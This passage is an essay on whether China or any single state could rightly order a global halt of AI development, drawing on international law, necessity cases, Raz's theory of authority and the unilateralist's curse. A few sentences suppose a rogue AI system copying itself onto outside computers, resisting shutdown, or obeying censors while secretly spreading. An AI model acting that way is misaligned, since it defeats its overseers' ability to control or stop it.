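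If either of them is right, China will find it easier to win votes on AI. But a government that joins for training and cheap models has not asked Beijing to make emergency decisions for it. Some members also have weak claims to represent their own people. Myanmar is on the list, presumably through the military-backed government that failed to win the country's UN seat.

WAICO could become stronger, since Magliveras suggests that it might adopt binding rules without a new treaty. If the members agreed that the Council could suspend dangerous projects on their territory, China could propose a halt, which the Council could approve or reject. At present, though, the laboratories with the strongest public models are in the United States, which has not joined.

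### AI as a public good

Xi said in July that China was always committed to providing international public goods relating to AI. Economists call something a public good if nobody can keep others from using it and one person's use leaves no less for everyone else. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, come close to meeting that definition. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 just before the Shanghai conference. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes it as one of the three best models on an independent index and much cheaper to run than its leading American rivals.

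The leadership also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years, cooperation centres with six regional groups, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. A thousand places a year is not many for the developing world. The models matter more, and they give many users abroad a benefit that American companies have mostly declined to offer.

Someone might argue that people who accept such benefits owe the provider some cooperation. The American philosopher Robert Nozick attacked this reasoning in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, your neighbours set up a public address system, and each takes a day to play music and tell stories over it. You have enjoyed listening, but Nozick denies that you must give up a day when your turn comes. Many philosophers think he went too far, and that people who willingly accept benefits should help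 provide them. Even so, a duty to contribute is much weaker than a duty to obey, so the neighbours could perhaps ask you to help with the electricity bill but couldn't forbid you to play your own records.

The halt would also take back much of what China has given. If the engineer in Nairobi is adapting Kimi K3 for Kenyan farmers, Beijing cannot delete the copy on her computer, and this independence is part of what makes open weights valuable. But a system that stopped all other AI development would stop her too. China might also limit the benefit in a milder way. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that government agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models.

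A more sophisticated defender would say the halt is itself the public good. If it prevented a catastrophe, everyone would be safer, including people who had opposed it. This could be a powerful argument that the halt was justified, but it doesn't show that the state that carried it out had a right to decide. Any country able to carry out the halt could make the same argument, and two of them might want to do it in incompatible ways.

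### Does Xi's own doctrine forbid the halt?

Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after the signing. The United States and China were then taking tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures aimed at the most advanced models, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. In the official text of his speech, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) asks how people should get along with thinking machines and how they can stay secure when algorithms take part in decisions. He says the whole international community has to answer these questions.

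Two of his remarks bear directly on the halt. *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (Xinhua, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI development should be a "symphony of international cooperation", not "a solo performance by a single country". He also urged countries to oppose stretching the idea of national security too far and "placing one country's security over that of others". Fortune (2026) reported the speech in the context of the American-led restrictions that keep some of the most advanced technology out of China, which were surely his main target.

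A lawyer for the Chinese laboratory could read the remarks narrowly, since Xi was talking about who gets to develop AI and about trade restrictions, and he didn't mention emergencies. But the halt would clearly be a solo performance, because it would stop every other country's AI development while one laboratory kept a system powerful enough to enforce it.

The remark about security leaves more room for argument. Xi opposed *overstretching* national security, so he presumably accepts some uses of it. He also called for AI to be secure and controllable, which China Today's *From solo to symphony* (2026), an official commentary, explains as keeping AI under human control at all times. A Chinese official could therefore defend the halt in Xi's terms, as a way to protect every country from systems that nobody could control.

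Chatham House points out, however, that human control in China effectively means control by Party bodies. People abroad would have to trust those bodies to protect everyone's security, not just China's or the Party's. American officials can also say that their export controls make the whole world safer, and some sincerely believe it. If a government's belief that it is protecting everyone were enough, Xi's complaint about Washington would fail.

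The speech does not legally prevent China from acting alone. A state can bind itself by a public statement, and in 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had done so when its leaders announced an end to atmospheric nuclear tests. But France's promise was specific. The speech's call for a symphony is much too vague to bind China, and Xi could also change his mind.

The doctrine still bears on whether China's leaders would have standing to order the halt. If they justified it by appealing to a shared future, they would be relying on a doctrine that countries should decide such things together. Ordering the halt alone would not prove that it was wrong, but the leaders could no longer claim that the doctrine gave them the right to order it.

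### Guterres and the seat at the table

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke at the same opening ceremony. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and said that all humanity must shape a technology that will shape its future. It also reports him saying that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" cannot govern AI and that every country should have a seat at the table. In February, at an AI summit in New Delhi, he had also warned against leaving the future of AI to a few countries or a few billionaires.

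China Today quotes his Shanghai remarks in support of WAICO, and they support China's case against a system controlled by a few rich countries or American companies. But if a handful of countries may not govern AI, a single country certainly may not. The principle would rule out an American halt, a Chinese halt and a private deal between the two. WAICO only partly meets this standard. Any state may join, and 38 states are more than a handful, but about 155 of the UN's 193 members were still outside it in November.

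The UN has its own arrangements for AI, which include everyone. In 2025 the General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). The dialogue first met in July 2026, the month China launched WAICO. Caixin Global (2026) describes WAICO as operating outside the UN system. Magliveras scorns the UN's efforts because they cannot produce binding law and nobody there is discussing a treaty.

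His criticism exposes a weakness in Guterres's position. Giving each country a voice in decisions does not settle what happens when countries disagree or run out of time. Guterres cannot settle it either, because the Charter makes him the UN's chief administrator and gives him no power to let one member act for the others. His approval of WAICO is therefore only welcome publicity for China.

### Whom people trust to regulate AI

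In early 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. It published these medians that October:

| Regulator | Median share who trust it |
|---|---|
| Their own country | 55% |
| European Union | 53% |
| United States | 37% |
| China | 27% |

The result is bad for China, but the choice of countries probably made it look worse. Ten of the 25 are in Europe, and only four later joined WAICO: Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa. Large majorities in Kenya and Nigeria had a favourable view of China in Pew's wider survey that year. The interviews also took place before Kimi K3 was released and before the American government banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, either of which may have changed some minds.

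Even a perfect survey would measure only popular acceptance, which does not give a government the right to act. Pew asked who would regulate AI effectively, which is a question about competence. It did not ask whether people wanted a government they trusted to regulate AI in their own country, let alone end its development there. Even if 80% of Kenyans had said they trusted China to regulate AI effectively, Beijing would still have needed Kenya's agreement to act there.

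By the same reasoning, low trust does not take away a government's rights, just as an unpopular judge can still pass sentence. But the survey can help predict how people would respond. A government that barely a quarter of people trust would struggle to persuade the world that its halt was for everyone's good, and laboratories would be more likely to hide from it or fight back.

### What China could claim

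All of these arguments support giving China a say, and some would also support China leading countries that chose to follow it.

| Ground | A voice in a joint decision | Leadership of willing states | A right to decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council seat | Yes, with a veto | Yes, if it can win the votes | No |
| Population | Yes, perhaps with extra weight | Not by itself | No |
| Shared future | Yes, like every country | Yes, by invitation | No |
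| Zhao's tianxia | Yes | Yes, if every member gains | No, since it needs a world institution |
| Bai's humane responsibility | Yes | Yes, if its conduct is humane | Possibly for a humane state that people abroad welcome, but China does not meet the test |
| Support through WAICO | Yes | Yes, within the terms that members ratify | No |
| Public goods | Yes | Yes, as a reason to trust it | No |

Taken together, these grounds may give China the best claim of any single state, but that would not make the claim sufficient. A defender might point out that no other country combines a permanent Security Council seat, 1.4 billion people, leading AI companies, 37 partners in an AI organization and a philosophy of the common good, though Americans would offer a different list. Even so, China would be like the most popular and generous person in a town with no elected mayor, who still has no authority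 to issue orders.

China could do a good deal of good by leading willing states. It could pause its own most dangerous projects, let foreign experts inspect its laboratories, and ask other countries to do the same under rules that applied to everyone. Each country that agreed would add its authority over its own territory. If Kenya ratified an agreement that let WAICO's Council suspend dangerous work, the Council would have authority to halt such work in Nairobi under its rules, but not in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

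## Could the act be justified without standing?

No state, including China, has the right to order the halt alone. But people sometimes act rightly without the authority to decide, like a passer-by who breaks a window to put out a fire. Lawyers call this necessity, and a defender of the halt could appeal to it. A bolder defence relies on Joseph Raz's view that a body can gain authority over people by serving them well.

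### Blowing up a house to save a city

On 24 December 1849 a fire was spreading through San Francisco, and John Geary, the city's chief magistrate, blew up a house in its path. The owners sued him. In *Surocco v. Geary*, Chief Justice Murray records that Geary argued in his defence both that his office gave him the authority to destroy the house and that he did it to stop the fire.

The California Supreme Court decided for Geary in 1853 because of the fire, not because he held office. According to Casebriefs' *Surocco v. Geary*, a person who destroys a house in good faith and under apparent necessity, to stop a fire, is not personally liable to the owner. A private citizen who blew up the house in the same circumstances would have had the same defence. So if necessity justified the halt, the laboratory would not need approval from Beijing or anyone else, and it would not matter whether the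 government was elected.

A legislature can make an official's judgement conclusive for people under its own laws. In *American Print Works v Lawrence*, an 1847 case about the great New York fire of 1835, the judge wrote that any citizen may destroy buildings to stop a fire, but must answer for misjudging the need. A statute let certain officers judge the need and made their judgement conclusive. No Kenyan law does this for the Politburo's or the American president's judgement about AI. In Nairobi, both would act at their own risk, as an ordinary citizen does.

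Some lawmakers also did not trust one officer to make this decision. The Federal Cases, a collection of old American court reports, describes a Nantucket dispute over a statute that compensated owners only if three fire wardens had ordered the demolition. The court struck down a bylaw that let one officer give the order in urgent cases.

### Necessity between states

States have a similar defence, necessity, but the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) limit it strictly. Breaking an obligation must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other states involved or of the international community. A state loses the defence if it helped to cause the danger, and necessity never excuses aggression. Once the danger passes, the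 obligation applies again, and the state may owe compensation.

Britain's response to the *Torrey Canyon* is a standard example. In March 1967 the tanker ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and began to leak oil. After other measures failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no government protested. Hungary had less success after it abandoned a Danube dam project it had agreed with Czechoslovakia, saying the dams threatened its environment and Budapest's drinking water. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected this defence because the danger was uncertain and Hungary had other ways to deal with it. But the court accepted that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is certain enough to happen.

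Manton's *Necessity in International Law* (2016) describes necessity as a defence for a state that breaks an obligation to a less endangered state. The halt fits this description badly, since a runaway AI would threaten Kenya as much as China. The shared danger makes the halt easier to defend in one way, because it might save Kenyans too. But it would also give Kenya's government as much reason as China's to want to judge the danger for itself.

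### Five conditions for the halt

The first condition is certainty. Everyone in San Francisco could see the flames, whereas experts disagree about whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. If a rival's system had copied itself onto outside computers and was resisting attempts to shut it down, the evidence would be almost as good as visible flames. A forecast that somebody might build such a system within ten years would be much weaker evidence.

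The government's alternatives depend on how much time is left. With a month, it could show its evidence to the rival's government, ask for inspectors or publish a warning. Even with a day, it might be able to disable the one dangerous system. Very few emergencies would require halting every laboratory on Earth.

The proportion condition is easy to satisfy. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than almost any harm the halt might do. Anyone who puts a small probability on extinction could therefore justify nearly anything, unless the other conditions are strict. The calculation must also include the risks of the halt, such as a nuclear war with a country that mistakes it for the start of an invasion.

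A reversible halt would be easier to defend than a permanent one, which could not be undone if the danger turned out to be imaginary. The laboratory could stop only the largest training runs, for 90 days, and let them resume automatically unless other governments voted to extend the pause.

Finally, necessity ends with the emergency. Firefighters leave once the fire is out, but the laboratory would still have a system that could stop anyone else from building one. Soares wanted such a group to pass later decisions to others, but nobody could make it do so. The problem is worse under one-party rule, because no domestic election can remove the leaders either. An American president would at least have to leave office, though the next president would inherit the system, and people abroad would still have no control over it.

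Necessity might therefore cover a short, narrow halt in a visible emergency, but it would not cover a lasting halt based on a forecast. The rule that a state cannot plead necessity if it helped cause the danger might exclude both China and the United States, since a laboratory able to stop all its rivals has probably been racing them for years.

### Raz's service conception

Necessity excuses an act by someone who has no right to decide. Raz's service conception would give the government real authority, meaning that people would have a duty to obey it. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

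- **Normal justification:** people act better on the reasons they already have if they follow the authority than if they follow their own judgement.
- **Independence:** on the matter in question, getting it right is more important than deciding for oneself.
- **Dependence:** the authority bases its commands on the reasons that apply to the people it commands.

In *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani (2021) describes a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member may not care about inflatable toys, but she wants the club to run well, and the board knows more about running it. So she follows the rule without reweighing the arguments each time.

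In 2006 Raz added that "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects". Kirby finds that this requirement conflicts with other parts of Raz's work. It leaves people who obey still using their own judgement about whom to obey, but without it, a government that is right about how people should live could have authority over citizens who reject its views. Placani doubts that people can often have the knowledge the requirement calls for, partly because they may have no way to compare the value of a better decision with the value of deciding for themselves.

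Raz explains when someone should obey a command, but a system that shuts down the engineer's computers in Nairobi gives her no command to obey. His theory applies better to an order that China's government might issue alongside the halt, such as a ban on training models above a certain size.

She might have good reason to obey that order. She doesn't want to die, and a government that had seen the laboratory's evidence might judge the danger much better than she could. Its authority would then cover dangerous training but not, for example, her work on a farming app. The order might also satisfy the independence condition, since most people would rather survive than make this decision themselves. That condition would be harder to satisfy if the danger were small and the ban delayed cures for common diseases.

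The dependence condition is more of a problem for the one-party government, because its leaders would have to base their decision on the reasons that apply to the engineer, not on protecting the Party or China's lead in AI. The engineer could not easily find out their actual reasons. As *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* explains, Raz's test doesn't require people to understand an authority's reasoning, only to assess its track record. But no government has a track record of halting dangerous AI.

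Several philosophers think the theory fails even when people would do better to obey. Darwall (2011) argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that the theory gives the wrong kind of reason for authority. Like Estlund's doctor, a government could be right about what is good for people without being entitled to demand it.

Others think that rulers need a special connection with the people they rule. Raz's *The Problem of Authority* defends his account against such criticisms and considers whether consent or membership of a community could create the connection. He gave consent only a small role. According to Kirby, it can make the difference for a government that almost passes the other tests. The engineer has neither consented to China's government nor joined its community, so neither could help establish its authority over her.

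Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that Raz can't convincingly explain where democratic authority comes from. Outvoted citizens often think they should obey a law even though they still believe their side had the better policy. If they are right, serving people well is not the only source of authority, and a government that does only that may lack something important.

In *You Can't Tell Me What to Do!*, Scherz applies Raz's theory to international institutions and asks what reasons a state has. This matters for the halt because Kenya, unlike the engineer, has a strong interest in governing itself. An order that an individual Kenyan would be wise to follow might still fail Raz's test for Kenya as a state.

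### Would a Chinese lead in AI be worse than an American one?

Both defences depend partly on how the actor would behave, and people disagree about whether China or the United States would behave better with the most powerful AI. Victor Shih, a political scientist who co-wrote one of the studies of Party promotions, has explained why China's leaders might be careful. In a May 2025 interview with Patel, *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, he said the Party fears that someone inside or outside it will use AI to take away its power, so it wants to develop "the brakes" along with the technology. Shih was almost certain that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, had people on site who could shut it down.

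Some writers on AI risk argue that the more a government cares about keeping power, the harder it should try to stop a system that might take power from everyone. American companies, by contrast, have mostly developed AI as fast as they could. These writers reach the odd conclusion that a Chinese lead might be safer even if the Party's motives were entirely selfish.

One reply is that the Party may be watching for the wrong danger. Shih's example of a reason to shut down an AI was that it produced material about Falun Gong faster than censors could remove it. A system that obeyed the censors while secretly copying itself might attract less attention. Another reply, from a reader in the discussion that Tomás B. started, was that China seemed to have few counterparts to the American and British organizations that study how advanced AI could escape control. A second reader cited a 2024 report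 by the consultancy Concordia AI, which found that Chinese experts did discuss such risks, including extinction.

Critics of a Chinese lead also worry that, even if the AI stayed under control, rulers could use it to keep themselves in power and their opinions dominant indefinitely. Slavery ended, and women gained the vote, partly because people could argue in public against laws that most of their rulers accepted. A society that stopped such arguments might never correct its worst mistakes, even if it kept everyone healthy and fairly content.

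Defenders reply that China's leadership has changed its outlook dramatically, most obviously when it turned from Mao's policies to markets after 1978. They also doubt that American checks and balances would survive such a system. One of Tomás B.'s readers expected China to share AI's wealth more fairly, but another replied that Xi opposes generous welfare payments and that American voters can change course every four years.

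It is consistent to fear both a rogue system and permanent rule. A party determined to keep power might be unusually quick to stop a runaway AI but also unusually reluctant to hand back control afterwards. That would make it a useful partner in an emergency but a poor choice to run the halt alone.

Most of this debate is about outcomes, although some of the claims are about rights:

| Claim | Outcomes or rights? |
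|---|---|
| The Party would stop a rogue system sooner | Outcomes |
| American companies and institutes do more safety research | Outcomes |
| China would share the wealth more widely | Outcomes |
| One-party control would prevent later moral progress | Outcomes |
| People should be able to replace their rulers | Rights, and perhaps better outcomes too |
| Nobody asked the people whose lives the AI would change | Rights |

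*Automatic Authorities* (2024), a philosophy paper on power and AI, argues that those who hold power need good purposes and proper procedures, and must also be the right people to use it. The paper finds it deeply counterintuitive that private companies, rather than the health authorities of liberal democracies, should settle a public health question, even if the companies weigh the values correctly. By the same reasoning, evidence that China would handle AI well could help justify the halt in an emergency without giving China a right to decide. The last claim in the table also counts against an American lead, at least for people outside the United States.

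### Five governments with good intentions

Any defence based on necessity relies on somebody judging the emergency correctly. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this is a problem even when everyone wants the best for the world. In one of its examples, 20 countries can each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, lowering the temperature for everybody.

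Suppose the halt would be harmful, and each of *N* governments has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it beneficial. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With five governments, each with a 10% chance of error, the probability that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one acts is about 41%.

| Governments able to act | Each wrong 10% of the time | Each wrong 5% of the time |
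|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 19% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% |

State approval does not remove the unilateralist's curse. It can reduce the risk if a government checks its laboratory's claims independently, because both would then have to make the same mistake, but not if the government simply trusts the laboratory. Even with independent checks, if five laboratories each ask their own government, there are still five separate decisions, any one of which could halt AI development everywhere.

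Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors in this position should be more cautious about acting alone. They can share evidence, or demand a larger expected benefit the more actors there are. An earlier version, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas 2013), also considers a rule under which only the tallest person able to act may decide. This would lift the curse, because there would be just one decision-maker, but nobody would accept it. "Only China decides" and "only Iceland decides" would lift it too, so a rule can solve the mathematical problem without giving anyone a good claim to decide.

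Bostrom and colleagues prefer that people defer to existing institutions, provided the curse would disappear if everyone did so. Deference to national governments fails this test, but a joint vote could pass it. If at least three of the five governments had to approve the halt, the chance of a wrongful approval would be under 1%. Giving each government a veto would create the opposite problem. If the halt were needed and each government had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that at least one would block it would again be 41%. They cite vetoes in the UN Security Council as real examples of this problem.

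*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support so much caution, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. People who defied the majority have often done a lot of good. This is a fair point about books and inventions, which others can reject or improve. The halt is more like Thomas Austin's decision in 1859 to bring a dozen or two rabbits to Australia for hunting. Their descendants spread across the country and destroyed large areas of farmland.

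### Reviewers who echo the leader

Regime type could affect the 10% figure, because governments differ in how well they catch their own mistakes. Suppose the laboratory's plan contains a fatal flaw. Three reviewers each miss it half the time, and any one who notices it can stop the plan. If they work independently, all three miss it only 12.5% of the time. If fear makes them repeat whatever the leader thinks, and the leader misses the flaw half the time, the group misses it 50% of the time. That is four times as often, with reviewers who are just as intelligent.

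Shih's account of Chinese politics resembles the second case. Members of the Politburo Standing Committee used to have roughly equal rank and sometimes overruled the Party leader. Xi has moved many decisions to smaller groups in which nearly everyone ranks below him, and Shih says nobody there would dare to disagree with him. But information does reach the top. Experts lecture the Politburo and answer unscripted questions, and Shih thinks Xi is probably better prepared than recent American leaders. Shih said China's zero-COVID policy went on so long because of the Party's instinct to protect its power rather than a lack of expertise.

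The worst example is the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward. Officials competed to report huge harvests, and the government claimed 375 million tonnes of grain for 1958, when the real figure was about 200 million. The state used the false numbers to decide how much grain to take from villages. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the policy in 1959, Mao removed him, and other officials learned to keep quiet. Tens of millions of people died.

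Recent studies suggest the problem goes beyond one disaster. The economist Luis Martínez compared governments' growth figures with satellite images of lights at night and estimated that autocracies exaggerate annual growth by about 35%. Jennifer Pan and Kaiping Chen found that Chinese local officials hid some complaints about corruption from their superiors, particularly those involving the officials' own political allies.

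Democracies can ignore good reviewers too. Before the invasion of Iraq, specialists at the US Energy Department judged that some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were unsuitable for enriching uranium. Other agencies overruled them, and the US government used the tubes as evidence of a nuclear programme. In Britain, a parliamentary inquiry into the Covid pandemic blamed groupthink among ministers and scientists for the delay in locking down in 2020. Both countries later published detailed accounts of what had gone wrong. Such accounts can help with later decisions, but they cannot undo an irreversible one.

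Evidence from war modestly favors democracies. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that democracies had won 93% of the wars they started, compared with about 60% for dictatorships, and attributed this partly to open debate beforehand. But the democratic figure rests on only about 15 wars, and leaders who need votes may choose easier opponents. Jessica Weeks later found large differences among authoritarian states. Governments whose leader could be removed by senior civilians were about as cautious as democracies about starting conflicts, while those dominated by one person took more risks and did worse. On Shih's account, China under Xi has moved from the safer kind toward the more dangerous kind.
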